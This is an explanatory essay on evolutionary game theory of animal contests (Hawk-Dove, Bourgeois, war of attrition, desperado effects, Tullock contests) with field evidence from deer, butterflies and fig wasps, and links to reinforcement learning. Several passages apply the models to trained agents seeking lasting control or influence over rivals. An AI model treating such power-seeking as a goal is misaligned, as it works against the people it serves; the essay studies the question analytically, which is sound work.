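If $C$ exceeds $V$, Hawks do better when their share $p$ is below $V/C$ and worse when it is above, so the share settles at $V/C$. If $V$ is at least as large as $C$, Hawks never do worse, and the population becomes all Hawk. A share of $V/C$ can mean that some animals always fight and the rest never do, or that each animal fights with probability $V/C$.

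The mixture is stable because it meets the second condition. Against an opponent that fights with probability $P=V/C$, every strategy earns the same, so the first condition doesn't apply. Against a mutant that fights with a different probability $P'$, the mixture earns $C(P-P')^2/2$ more than the mutant earns against its own kind, which is always positive.

Suppose the prize is worth 50 and an injury subtracts 100. Half the population then plays Hawk, and two Hawks meet in a quarter of contests. A Dove gets 25 against another Dove and nothing against a Hawk, so it averages 12.5, as does a Hawk. If all were Doves, each would average 25, but that population would be unstable because a lone Hawk would get 50 every time.

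More dangerous weapons make this population better off because they deter more animals from playing Hawk. If an injury reduces an animal's payoff by 200, only a quarter of the animals play Hawk and the average payoff rises to 18.75. If an injury reduces it by 40, they all play Hawk and the average falls to 5.

### Retaliation

Hawks and Doves can't change their behaviour in response to an opponent's. Maynard Smith and Price had already simulated five strategies that could, with 2,000 contests for each pairing. On each move an animal could use a harmless tactic, use a dangerous one or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of causing serious injury. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury, with small adjustments for scratches and time saved.

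One of the five, Retaliator, starts with harmless tactics and uses dangerous ones only if its opponent does. In a population of Retaliators, each averages 29.0 per contest. A Hawk averages −18.1 because its opponents fight back. A Bully, which attacks but backs down if it meets continued resistance, averages 11.9. Restraint can therefore benefit an individual that will fight if attacked, because others do worse by attacking it and it avoids the harm that comes from starting fights.

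On the strict definition, Retaliator just misses being stable. A Mouse, which never attacks and flees if attacked, also averages 29.0 among Retaliators, because neither starts a fight. Retaliators do no better than Mice against Mice either, so Mice can become more common by chance. A fifth strategy, Prober-Retaliator, occasionally attacks to test an opponent and continues if it meets no resistance. Once Mice make up more than about 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliators replace Retaliators. Maynard Smith and Price note that young, old and sick animals would behave like Mice in any case. Small amounts of unprovoked aggression can therefore be advantageous wherever some opponents reliably fail to defend themselves.

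Maynard Smith and Parker report that Gale and Eaves found a second, much less peaceful stable outcome of the same game, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies. With the payoffs from the original simulation, roughly 58% of the population are Hawks. Retaliators can't invade because they lose too much against the Hawks. The weapons and prizes are the same in both outcomes, and the population's earlier behaviour determines which one it reaches.

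Large changes in the payoffs can remove restraint. If a single dangerous move has a 90% chance of causing serious injury, striking first usually settles the contest and Hawk becomes stable. Hawk also wins if retreating unhurt is penalised as heavily as an injury. Maynard Smith and Price compare that case to a species in which each animal fights only once and its reproduction depends entirely on the result. Raising the penalty for injury to 500, to represent a long-lived animal with many chances to mate, favours caution even more strongly.

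### Ownership and fighting ability

Animals can avoid many fights if they can see some difference between themselves. Maynard Smith and Parker considered a rule, later named Bourgeois, under which an animal fights if it owns the disputed site and yields if it is the intruder. Suppose the prize is worth 50, an injury subtracts 100, and each animal is the owner in half its contests. If all the animals follow this rule, they never fight, and each averages 25 per contest.

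A Hawk mutant wins 50 as owner, because the intruder yields, but averages −25 as intruder, because the owner fights back. Its overall average is 12.5. A Dove mutant also averages 12.5, because it shares the prize as owner and gets nothing as intruder. Bourgeois therefore satisfies the first condition against both. In general, it resists Hawks when $C$ is greater than $V$, the same condition that keeps an ordinary population from becoming all Hawk. The half-Hawk mixture isn't stable once animals can recognise ownership, because Bourgeois does as well against the mixture as the mixture does against itself, and does better against Bourgeois than the mixture does.

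This calculation doesn't require the owner to be stronger or to value the site more. Ownership works like a coin toss that both animals can see. The reverse rule, under which owners leave and intruders take over, is equally stable on these payoffs. Maynard Smith and Parker call such rules paradoxical and give reasons why evolution would seldom reach them. For instance, if owners have more to gain, a population that begins by ignoring ownership can evolve towards owners winning but not towards intruders winning.

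Differences in fighting ability, which biologists call resource holding potential, can also settle contests. Parker's 1974 model, which Maynard Smith contrasts with his own, mainly concerned ritual contests that reliably show who would win a serious fight. Suppose the prize is worth 50, an injury means a loss of 25, and the larger animal wins 80% of fights. Animals that couldn't judge size would all play Hawk, because the prize is larger than the loss from injury. But the smaller animal gains 50 with probability 0.2 and loses 25 with probability 0.8, an average loss of 10, so it does better to retreat. It would fight only if the loss from injury were less than 12.5.

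Maynard Smith and Parker find that animals that can learn who is stronger only by fighting should fight longer when each round reveals less. In their example, the prize is worth 10 and successive defeats reduce the loser's payoff by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the stronger animal always wins a round, the loser should leave after its first defeat. If the stronger animal wins 70% of rounds, the stable strategy is to leave after the third defeat. If the two are equally strong, the rounds reveal nothing, and in the stable population 28% leave after one defeat and 72% after four. *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (Parker and Rubenstein, 1981) likewise concludes that selection favours short contests when fighting greatly reduces payoffs, the rounds are informative and the difference in ability is large.

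Once others yield to apparent strength, an animal benefits from looking stronger than it is. Maynard Smith and Parker show that features such as manes, which make an animal look bigger but not fight better, can spread if opponents can't detect the bluff. Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams (1998), in *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games*, describe a model in which a resident that threatens an intruder is more exposed to injury if the intruder attacks. In the stable outcome, the strongest and weakest residents threaten, but those in between don't. The weakest gain most from a successful threat because they have no other way to keep an intruder out.

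### The war of attrition

The Hawk and Dove game assumes that two Doves settle who gets the prize without any loss of fitness. But if neither can hurt the other, the winner may be the one that waits longer. Maynard Smith modelled this as a war of attrition. Each animal chooses how long to persist, waiting reduces the fitness of both equally, and the contest ends when one gives up.

No fixed waiting time is stable. If everyone waited for a cost of 20, a mutant willing to wait for 21 would win every contest. If everyone were willing to wait for more than the prize was worth, a mutant that left at once would do better. The stable strategy is random, with the cost $x$ that an animal will accept drawn from the distribution

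$$p(x)=\frac{1}{V}e^{-x/V}$$

An animal that follows this rule has a constant chance of giving up at each moment. While its opponent waits through a small cost $dx$, the animal gives up with probability $dx/V$. The opponent's expected gain from waiting is therefore $V\times dx/V=dx$, which equals the cost. Waiting longer is never better or worse than leaving, so no other strategy does better against a population that follows this rule.

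On average, the two animals together lose as much by waiting as the prize is worth. If the prize is worth 50, each animal loses an average of 25 per contest. Each also wins half the time, for an average gain of 25, so its average net gain is zero. Maynard Smith explains that this doesn't mean the animals starve, because the value of winning contested food is only the effort that the loser must spend to find a similar item, not all the energy the food contains.

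The result weakens the case for all-Dove populations, because peaceful competition can waste as much as fighting. The Doves' average of 25 assumed that they settle contests without loss. If they settle by a war of attrition instead, they average nothing against each other, as they do against Hawks. With the earlier prize of 50 and loss of 100 from injury, the stable share of Hawks then rises from one half to two thirds.

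A visible difference between the contestants can prevent the waste here too. If the first to arrive will wait longer than the prize is worth and the latecomer leaves at once, neither can gain by changing strategy, and neither spends any time waiting. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) found a continuum of unequal equilibria in the war of attrition, besides the single random rule. Two contestants with the same abilities, competing for the same prize, can therefore end up with very different shares, as the agents in Reddi and Vinnicombe's crossing experiment did.

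### Animals with nothing to lose

The Bourgeois strategy seems to settle contests with little fighting, but it disadvantages animals that never become owners. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, argues that the value of winning and the harm from losing depend on how the rest of the population behaves. Where others respect ownership, a site is worth more, because the winner is likely to keep it. An intruder also loses less by being injured, because an intruder that obeys the rule has poor prospects anyway.

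Suppose that breeding requires a territory, a territory is worth 50, and an animal without one has a 10% chance of ever finding a vacancy. If it respects owners, it can expect 5. If it attacks an owner, with an even chance of winning and certain death if it loses, it can expect 25. Even an intruder with a 20% chance of winning can expect 10. As vacancies become rarer, what the animal loses by dying approaches zero, so $C$ no longer exceeds $V$. Grafen calls this the desperado effect.

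Grafen's argument applies when territories last, breeding depends on them and vacancies are rare. It covers any difference that makes some animals permanent losers, including adult size. Age is an exception if older animals win, because a young animal can wait until it is older. Grafen concludes that ownership rules can settle minor disputes, but that animals should fight seriously over long-term territories, even at the risk of death. On this account, a convention that gives one side lasting control also gives the other side a reason to break it, unless that side still has something to lose by fighting.

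Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, built such feedback into a model of territory owners and floaters, which are animals without territories. When floaters fight, some die, so the survivors face less competition for vacancies. That makes waiting more attractive and can stop fighting from spreading to all floaters. For owners, however, fewer floaters mean fewer challenges, which makes a territory worth more and gives them more reason to defend it.

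Kokko and colleagues then drew 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fighting risk and how often floaters visit occupied territories. Each population started with everyone fighting, and 398 stayed that way. In 592, floaters evolved to respect owners fully or partly, and in 10, owners evolved to give way to intruders. A population in which neither side fought was never stable. Universal fighting lasted when floaters died quickly, rarely found territories and ran little risk in a fight.

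These counts show that neither fighting nor convention is rare in the model. They don't show how likely either is in nature or elsewhere, because the model's settings were drawn evenly from chosen ranges, and real settings may not be spread that way. The starting point also matters, because the paradoxical outcome was stable in many settings where evolution from universal fighting didn't reach it.

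Enquist and Leimar (1990), in *The evolution of fatal fighting*, studied when animals should fight to the death. In their model, a contest is a sequence of exchanges in which the animals learn about each other's strength, and it ends when one gives up or dies. One important factor is the value of the contested prize relative to the value of the future. Cronin and Monnin (2010), in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, give the condition under which fatal fighting can arise as

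$$\frac{V_o}{V}<1-r$$

where $V$ is the value of the contest, $V_o$ is the value of the future outside it and $r$ is the relatedness of the contestants. For unrelated animals, $r$ is zero, so fatal fighting can arise when the contest is worth more than the rest of life. For full sisters in an ant colony, $r$ is 0.75, and the future must be worth less than a quarter of the prize.

By this formula, animals with no future outside the contest should fight even close relatives. Cronin and Monnin show that they may still do better to give way if a fight could kill both. In their model, two ant queens compete for one colony, and workers will kill the second-born if she doesn't fight. Her sister would then inherit the colony and pass on many of the same genes. Fighting on equal terms gives the second-born a chance to win, but both queens may die. She does better to give way if the probability that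 a fight kills both exceeds $(1-r)/(1+r)$, which is one seventh for full sisters. An animal with nothing else to lose can therefore have reason to hold back if it benefits from its rival's success.

### What a longer horizon changes

A longer future can make animals more cautious. In a model by Mesterton-Gibbons, animals search for breeding sites over several periods. Only Hawk is stable when few survive from one period to the next, but a rule based on ownership can replace it when survival is more likely. But a longer future also increases the value of a lasting prize, and the Hawk and Dove formula can separate the two effects.

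The three cases below are an original calculation from that formula, not a published result. For an animal, the discount factor γ can represent the chance of surviving each step. A payoff of 1 at every step, starting now, is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. An animal receives this payoff for as long as it lives, whether or not it wins the prize, so if it dies it loses the whole amount.

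| Prize | Cost to the loser of a fight | Hawk share at γ = 0.9 | Hawk share at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, received once | Death, which forfeits 1 per step | 5/10 = 0.5 | 5/100 = 0.05 |
| 0.5 per step | Death, which forfeits 1 per step | 5/10 = 0.5 | 50/100 = 0.5 |
| 0.5 per step | 10, paid once | 5/10 = 0.5 | 50/10, so all Hawk |

In the first case, a longer horizon increases what the animals can lose but not what they can win, so fighting becomes rare. In the second, a longer horizon multiplies the prize and the loss from dying by the same factor, so the share of Hawks doesn't change. In the third, only the prize grows, and every animal plays Hawk once γ reaches 0.95, where a prize of 0.5 per step is worth 10.

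The third case most resembles a struggle for lasting influence among agents that can recover from defeat. In Perolat and colleagues' apple game, for example, the beam removed an agent for only 25 steps, which limits how much reward an agent can lose to a hit, however long the horizon is. Seizing control is also worth less when rivals are strong enough to take it back. If the winner has a 10% chance of losing control at each step, a prize of 0.5 per step is worth only about 4.6 at γ = 0.99, and the Hawk share in the third case falls from 1 to 0.46.

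Delay has the opposite effect on the second case. If the benefit of control starts 20 steps after the fight, the share of Hawks is about 0.06 at γ = 0.9 and 0.41 at γ = 0.99. Agents with short horizons rarely fight for a benefit that distant, so a longer horizon can increase fighting even when defeat is fatal.

Grafen's argument also changes how much an animal loses by dying. If an animal without a territory can expect only 0.1 per step, then at γ = 0.99 it loses 10 by dying instead of 100. A lasting prize of 0.5 per step is still worth 50, so every animal plays Hawk in the second case too. A longer horizon doesn't restrain an agent that expects the additional time to be nearly worthless.

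### Spending on influence

In Hawk and Dove, players choose whether to fight, but an agent seeking influence can often choose how much effort to invest. Economists use contests of this second kind to study lobbying, where several parties spend money to win a favour and the losers don't get their money back. Amann and Leininger (1996) trace work on such spending to Gordon Tullock, among others, and list patent races and arms races as other contests in which everyone pays.

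In the Tullock contest, each of $n$ contestants chooses an amount to spend, and its chance of winning a prize $V$ equals its share of the total. If contestant $i$ spends $x_i$ and the others together spend $S$, its expected gain is

$$V\frac{x_i}{x_i+S}-x_i$$

It should spend until one more unit of effort raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit, which gives

$$\frac{VS}{(x_i+S)^2}=1$$

If all contestants spend the same amount $x$, then $S=(n-1)x$, and solving for $x$ gives

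$$x=\frac{V(n-1)}{n^2}$$

Total spending is $V(n-1)/n$. For a prize of 50, the amounts are:

| Contestants | Spent by each | Spent in total | Expected net gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 45 | 0.5 |

A lone contestant puts in almost no effort, since any effort wins the prize. The first rival raises effort the most. After that, each additional rival increases the total effort but reduces how much each contestant puts in, because each one's chance of winning shrinks. An experimenter who added rivals and measured each agent's effort could find it falling, even though the group was wasting more effort overall.

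The prize can also be something that a contestant already has and could lose to a rival, so the same formula covers spending on protection. Under this formula, one agent's effort provokes another's only up to a point. The best response to a single rival that spends 12.5 is to spend 12.5. If the rival spends 30, the best response falls to about 8.7, and at 50 or more it is zero. Heavy investment by one side can start a race among moderate spenders or make an opponent give up.

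Spending rises in proportion to the value of the prize. If influence brings 0.5 per step for as long as the agent lasts, each of two contestants spends 1.25 at γ = 0.9 and 12.5 at γ = 0.99. Nobody risks injury in this contest, so it resembles the third horizon case, in which a longer future makes winning more valuable without making losing much worse. This assumes a single winner. The contestants have less to compete for if influence is easy to share or a second gap opens in the wall.

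### Aggression and power-seeking

These models predict that the agents at the gap will be aggressive if control of the gap lasts, losing a struggle does little harm and the loser has no good food elsewhere. If defeat is permanent and each side has plenty to eat, most agents should give way when challenged. The agents are likely to follow a convention if both can see who arrived first or who is stronger, provided that the one that yields keeps enough food to make yielding worthwhile. These conditions can change during a contest, since taking too much food from a cautious opponent may make it desperate.

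Fighting and seeking power are different behaviours. A Hawk that fights over a single meal may gain nothing that helps it later, and if it risks its life, it risks all its future options for a small reward. An agent that stores food gains power without attacking anyone. In the first horizon case at γ = 0.99, an animal that gives up a prize of 5 rather than risk a future worth 100 also protects its power, although an observer would see only a retreat. Aggression and power-seeking coincide most clearly in the third case, where an agent can win lasting control by fighting and has only a limited amount to lose.

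Control can also exist without fighting. A Bourgeois owner decides who uses its site because it is ready to fight and intruders habitually yield. This complicates field tests, because observers may record no fights where every intruder respects ownership, even though owners control all the territory.

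## What observed animal contests show

Most fights between animals of the same species end without serious injury. The exceptions tend to occur where the prize is large and the loser would have few later chances to reproduce. The models predicted both patterns. They did less well at predicting how ownership affects contests, and later researchers rejected the usual explanation of the best-known field test.

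Even a small yearly risk of injury or death adds up over a lifetime. *The Functions of Antlers* (Clutton-Brock, 1982) reports that on the Scottish island of Rhum, up to 6% of red deer stags suffer a permanent injury in each autumn mating season, or rut, and about 25% show some damage. It also quotes the biologist Valerius Geist's calculation that if fights kill 4% of bull moose a year and the survivors rut for ten years, more than 30% will eventually die in a fight. Geist also found wounds on 19% of the 21 mature mule deer bucks he observed in one season, although Maynard Smith and Price used mule deer as an example of restraint.

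### Owners and intruders

In the summer of 1976, Nick Davies spent a little over a month watching speckled wood butterflies near Oxford. Males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor. When a second male arrives, the two spiral upwards together for a few seconds, and then the intruder leaves. In an interview for *Revisiting Davies 1978* (Sridhar, 2018), Davies described netting owners, letting another male settle in each patch and then releasing the original owner. The newcomer won every time, even if it had been there for only a few minutes. Owners that Davies released into empty patches quickly took them back, which suggested that the netting hadn't made them unable to hold a territory. In five cases he slipped a second male into an occupied patch unnoticed. When the two males met, they fought for much longer than usual.

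This looked like the Bourgeois rule, with ownership settling contests and real fights happening only when both males had reason to behave as owners. Later observations didn't fit. Leimar and McNamara (2023) report in *Game theory in biology* that owners that left a patch of their own accord typically won it back from whichever male had moved in. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, experimented on two populations of the butterfly and concluded that it doesn't use ownership as an arbitrary signal. They also ruled out that owners win because they are warmer. They think that the more aggressive males become owners, and that winning makes them more likely to win again.

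Davies now agrees that arbitrary rules are unlikely to settle most contests in nature. He thinks the contests of 1976 were short because sunny patches became vacant so often that most males eventually got one, so a serious fight wasn't worthwhile. This fits Grafen's argument that animals should fight hard over territories when vacancies are rare. Contests filmed in the same species for *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly* (Wickman and Wiklund, 1983) averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days and became shorter later. A patch is worth having, since owners mated about twice as often as other males in an enclosure with one sunny patch (Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues, 2007, *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*).

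The spiral flights may not be fights. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* suggests that a male may be chasing the other male as a possible mate, and give up sooner if the other looks less attractive. The "winner" would then be the male whose pursuer lost interest first.

The same problem could arise with the agent in the gap. If the most forceful agents are the ones that reach the gap, they will keep winning there even if no agent has learned to respect possession. Swapping the agents' positions, as Davies did with his butterflies, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

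Possession can also become more valuable with time. Krebs, in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, removed pairs of birds from their territories and released them after other pairs had moved in. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to defeat the former owners. Davies didn't find this effect in his butterflies, though he had expected it on the theory that an animal values a place more once it has learned its way around. He thought the butterflies had little to learn because a patch of sunlight moves across the woodland floor all day.

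### Judging an opponent's strength

Evidence from red deer better supports the prediction that animals assess each other before fighting. Rival stags stand apart and take turns roaring. They may then walk side by side, and only some pairs go on to lock antlers. Clutton-Brock and Albon found that roaring alone settled about half of these disputes, according to *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function*.

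Roaring can settle a dispute only if it carries information that a weak stag can't easily fake. Reby, McComb and colleagues tested this in *Red deer stags use formants as assessment cues during intra-sexual agonistic interactions* by playing altered roars to stags. Formants are resonances that depend on the length of the vocal tract, and a longer tract usually means a larger animal. Stags paid more attention, and roared back more, when the formants indicated a larger caller. *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency* reports a similar experiment that found no response to changes in pitch, although the sample was small. Stags therefore seem to listen for size. Both experiments measured attention and replies to a loudspeaker, so neither shows that a stag retreats because of what it hears.

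Antlers are a less certain signal. Clutton-Brock found little good evidence that stags judge each other by natural differences in antler size, because many studies that reported a link compared animals of very different ages. But a stag that loses much of its antlers falls in rank and is more likely to be challenged, so antlers apparently protect a stag even when it isn't fighting.

Maynard Smith and Price explained restraint in animal fights mainly by the threat of retaliation. Drawing on later work, Leimar and McNamara argue that the amount of future reproduction an animal risks by fighting matters more. The weapons of many species have evolved from small, dangerous spikes into large structures suited to display and pushing. The stings of honeybee queens and the jaws of male fig wasps haven't changed in this way, because these animals often do best by killing their rivals.

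### The value of the prize

Clutton-Brock, Albon and colleagues (1979) found in *The logical stag* that red deer stags also fought most often and most intensely where the potential benefits were high, and tended to avoid opponents they were unlikely to beat. Successful fighters had more offspring than other stags of the same age. These are field observations, so other differences between times or places could explain part of the pattern.

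Leese and Blatt (2021), in *Sex Differences in How Territory Quality Affects Aggression in Convict Cichlids*, varied the value of the prize by giving fish a territory with bare substrate, a nest site, or a nest site and a constant supply of food. After three days they introduced an intruder of the same size. Territory quality affected how much the residents displayed, but not how often they bit or chased. The prediction therefore held for threats but not for attacks, at least over this range of values.

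The desert spider *Agelenopsis aperta* competes aggressively for territories in dry places, where prey is scarce. Spiders suited to wooded streamsides, where plentiful prey makes a territory less valuable, are less aggressive. But one streamside population with abundant prey contains both types, possibly because spiders from the surrounding dry land keep moving in and breeding there.

This resembles the persistence claim, because aggression remains common where local conditions no longer favour it. But if migration is the cause, the spiders inherit their aggression from ancestors that needed it, so their behaviour wouldn't show that an individual spider learned to be aggressive under scarcity and stayed aggressive once food was plentiful.

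### Fights to the death

In many fig wasp species, wingless males hatch inside a fig, mate there and die. Some males have armoured bodies and jaws that can cut off a rival's head. W. D. Hamilton, who developed the theory of how selection acts on relatives, expected males to fight less in species where competitors are more closely related. Alternatively, fighting may depend on how many mating opportunities a male has left.

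A comparison of 25 species tested both predictions. Researchers collected nearly ripe figs and scored the males' wounds from 0 to 8, with a lost antenna counting as 0.5 and a lost head as 8. They estimated relatedness from the ratio of males to females, which varies with the number of mothers that lay eggs in a fig. West, Pen and Griffin explain in *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives* that neither average injury nor the share of severely injured males was correlated with how closely the males were related. Males were more badly injured in species with fewer females per fig. After allowing for the species' shared ancestry, the number of females accounted for about 28% of the variation in average injury. This supports the second prediction but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

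Relatedness fails to restrain the wasps because the males compete for a fixed number of females. In an invented example, five equally related males share ten females, so each can expect two matings. If one male kills another, each of the four survivors can expect 2.5. The killer gains 0.5, the other three survivors gain 1.5 between them, and the victim loses 2. If a relative's matings count in proportion to relatedness $r$, the killer's overall gain is

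$$0.5+1.5r-2r=0.5(1-r)$$

If he dies instead, he loses 2 and his relatives gain 2, an overall loss of $2(1-r)$. Relatedness reduces the gain and the loss by the same factor, so it doesn't affect whether he should fight. He needs a better than 80% chance of winning, whether his rivals are brothers or strangers. With only one rival, he needs a better than 50% chance. Relatedness did discourage killing in Cronin and Monnin's condition, because an animal that died lost a future that its relatives couldn't take over, whereas in the fig they take over all of it.

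The number of females matters because it affects how much a male risks when he fights for a mating. If five males share five females, each can expect only one mating, so he risks one mating to gain one. If they share 500, he risks about 100 matings to gain one.

Hamilton's idea is hard to test in some species because brothers rarely meet. In *Fighting in fig wasps*, Cook, Reuter and colleagues used genetic markers to identify brothers in three species and found that few figs contained any. All the fights they observed were between unrelated males, and about 20% were between males of different species. If those males weren't competing for the same females, they were taking a risk for no benefit, perhaps because they attack any similar male they meet. That rule could work well against real rivals but also cause useless fights with others.

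Nematode worms give clearer evidence that the prize and the number of rivals both affect whether animals fight. In one species, several generations can live in a single dead insect and produce up to 300,000 worms. A male that invades the insect early has few rivals, and by killing them he can have all the founding females to himself. Males that develop later inside the insect face many more rivals. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* reports that when researchers put two invading males together, one killed the other in more than half of the pairs, but males of the later type rarely killed each other.

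More rivals don't always mean less fighting. *Male-male lethal combat in the quasi-gregarious parasitoid Anastatus disparis (Hymenoptera: Eupelmidae)* reports that fights between males of this parasitic wasp became more intense as the number of competitors rose, possibly because the males met more often. An experimenter who adds rivals to a training environment should therefore record how often agents meet as well as how hard they fight.

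### Rank and the effects of winning

Rank is the closest counterpart in animals to lasting influence. A high-ranking animal can often take food or mates without a new fight each time, because others give way. *Low Frequency Groans Indicate Larger and More Dominant Fallow Deer (Dama dama) Males* found that rank was more strongly related to a male's mating success than any other factor it examined. The males settled most of their rank relationships without physical contact, before the rut began. *Insights into the evolution of social systems and species from baboon studies* reports that high-ranking male baboons sire more offspring, and that high-ranking females become fertile again sooner after giving birth.

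Contests for rank in mammals can lead to expulsion from the group, severe injury or death, according to *Dominance rank, facial morphology and testes size in male white-faced capuchins*. Holding a high rank often takes less risk and effort. *The epigenetic impacts of social stress* describes how a dominant male primate in a settled group may need little more than eye contact to keep others in their place. But the high testosterone that can support aggressive behaviour also uses energy and weakens the immune system, as Muehlenbein and Watts (2010) note in *The costs of dominance*.

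High rank may also protect an animal from attack, but how much it does so depends on how the other animals behave. In most baboon troops with a stable hierarchy, low-ranking males have raised levels of stress hormones. This was true of one wild troop until a tuberculosis outbreak. *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* reports that in the mid-1990s, high-ranking males in the troop rarely attacked low-ranking ones, whose stress hormones were no longer raised. High rank still seemed to bring more offspring, although the estimates were rough. A low-ranking male in such a troop has less reason to seek rank for protection, but he may still seek it for mates.

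Winning or losing a fight can change how an animal behaves towards opponents it has never met. Biologists call this a winner effect if a victory makes further victories more likely, and a loser effect if a defeat makes further defeats more likely. *Aminergic Control of Social Status in Crayfish Agonistic Encounters* paired crayfish that had won or lost the day before with inexperienced strangers.

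| Crayfish with experience | Opponent without experience | Experienced crayfish won |
|---|---|---|
| Small winner | Large | 16 of 23 |
| Large loser | Small | 1 of 16 |

The larger animal normally has the advantage, so these are large effects. However, a small crayfish that beats its first opponent may have been unusually aggressive from the start. Kemp and Wiklund found the same problem with the butterflies.

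*Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence* reports an experiment that assigned wins and losses to fish as separate treatments, with 480 contests in total, 60 for each of eight treatments. Fish that had lost the day before were less likely than fish that had won to threaten or attack a new opponent, and less likely to win contests that didn't escalate. The previous day's contest had more effect on fish that had lost a month earlier than on fish that had won a month earlier, so the older result still mattered.

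This is good evidence that competition can teach individuals to behave in ways that carry over to new rivals, but some animals learn to dominate and others learn to yield. Averaging over a group could hide both effects. *Female Dominance over Males in Primates* describes models in which these effects create a hierarchy among individuals that start out identical, much as chance gave one of Reddi and Vinnicombe's agents the right of way.

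The effects aren't universal. In olive fruit flies, males that had lost two physical fights were about as aggressive as males that had won two, according to *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly*. Fighting seems to make these flies more aggressive whether they win or lose.

### Differences between animals and trained agents

Animals bring inherited behaviour to their first contest. Over many generations, natural selection shaped the fig wasp's jaws and its readiness to use them, so a fight between two wasps doesn't show that either learned to fight. The fish experiment is closer to training because the fish changed within their own lifetimes, but evolution had already shaped how they respond to a win or a loss. Leimar and McNamara describe recent models in which animals form hierarchies by a process similar to reinforcement learning. However, an animal's built-in responses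 may differ from anything an algorithm would produce from scratch.

Death is also usually a greater loss for an animal than for a software agent. A stag that dies in a fight loses all its future offspring, and that risk is a large part of why stags hold back. A software agent that dies in a game usually loses only the reward it could still have earned in that episode. Its policy remains, and training can use the defeat to improve it. Designers can increase the loss from defeat by ending the episode early or adding a penalty.

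A stag inherits a body whose size affects both its roar and its strength, which makes the roar hard to fake. Two copies of a policy, by contrast, may have identical abilities and no reliable way to show which would win. They might fight more as a result, or settle on a convention based on something else both can observe.

The animal studies are also a poor test of the persistence claim. Winner effects persist against new opponents, but an opponent is still present.

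## From evolution to training, and influence as protection

Natural selection makes a behaviour more common by multiplying the animals that show it, while reinforcement learning makes a single agent more likely to repeat it. In simple games the two processes follow the same equation, so some results from the contest models also hold for trained agents. Other results change, because one learner corresponds to a population of animals, and two rivals that learn separately correspond to two populations.

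### A learning rule that behaves like a population

Replicator dynamics describe a large population in which each strategy spreads according to how much better than average it does. If a share $x_i$ of the population plays strategy $i$, which earns $f_i$ on average, and the whole population averages $\bar f$, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\,(f_i-\bar f)$$

With a prize of 50 and an injury that subtracts 100, a Hawk earns $25-50x$ more than a Dove when a share $x$ of the population plays Hawk. The equation becomes

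$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)(25-50x)$$

so the share settles at one half, the stable mixture from the Hawk and Dove game. The factor $x$ also means that a rare strategy spreads slowly at first, however well it pays. An absent strategy never appears, because the equation leaves out mutation.

In Cross learning, one of the simplest reinforcement rules, an agent plays each action $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and receives a reward $r$ between 0 and 1. It then raises the probability of the action it played by $\alpha r(1-\pi_i)$, where α is a small step size, and lowers the other probabilities so that the total stays at 1. The Hawk and Dove payoffs fit this rule if they are rescaled so that −25 becomes 0 and 50 becomes 1. If α is 0.1 and an agent plays Hawk half the time, playing Hawk against a Dove gives it a reward of 1 and raises its probability of playing Hawk to 0.55. Playing Dove against the same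 opponent gives it a reward of 2/3 and raises its probability of playing Dove to about 0.53. Any rewarded action becomes more likely after the agent tries it, and a larger reward produces a larger increase.

On average, action $i$ gains $\alpha r_i(1-\pi_i)$ when the agent plays it and loses $\alpha r_j\pi_i$ when the agent plays some other action $j$. Weighting each case by its probability gives

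$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\pi_i]=\alpha\,\pi_i\Big(r_i-\sum_j\pi_j r_j\Big)$$

which is the replicator equation with an agent's probabilities in place of population shares. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a learning model of this kind converges to the replicator dynamics as time becomes continuous, meaning that the steps become ever smaller and more frequent. Chance then averages out. In a working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin give conditions for the match. Where those conditions fail, the replicator process still matters, but a second effect enters, called probability matching: a tendency to choose actions in proportion to how often they succeed.

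When the steps have a fixed size, the match can also fail over a long run. A streak of luck can push the agent so close to always playing one action that it almost never tries the other again. In the same way, a useful strategy can die out by chance when evolution acts on a small population.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) surveys later work that extended the link to other algorithms and to games with several states. But a neural network that learns to cross a map differs greatly from a table of two probabilities, because an update in one situation changes its behaviour in others and it can learn to respond to what it sees. The contest models are therefore more reliable for predicting the direction in which training changes behaviour than for predicting where that change stops.

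### One shared policy or two separate learners

Suppose a single policy controls both contestants and currently plays Hawk 60% of the time. Hawk's expected payoff is then $0.6\times(-25)+0.4\times 50=5$, while Dove's is $0.4\times 25=10$. Training therefore makes both contestants play Hawk less often, until the policy reaches 50% and the two actions have the same expected payoff.

The contestants could instead each have their own policy. If the first plays Hawk 60% of the time and the second 50%, the second would earn 5 more on average from Dove than from Hawk, so it plays Hawk less. Hawk then does better for the first, which plays it more. Each change reinforces the other until one agent always plays Hawk and earns 50 per contest, while the other always plays Dove and earns nothing. Neither can earn more by changing its policy alone, because the agent that plays Dove would average −25 if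 it switched to Hawk.

Near the even mixture, write $a$ and $b$ for how far the two agents' Hawk probabilities are above one half. The replicator equations become approximately

$$\frac{da}{dt}=-12.5\,b,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=-12.5\,a$$

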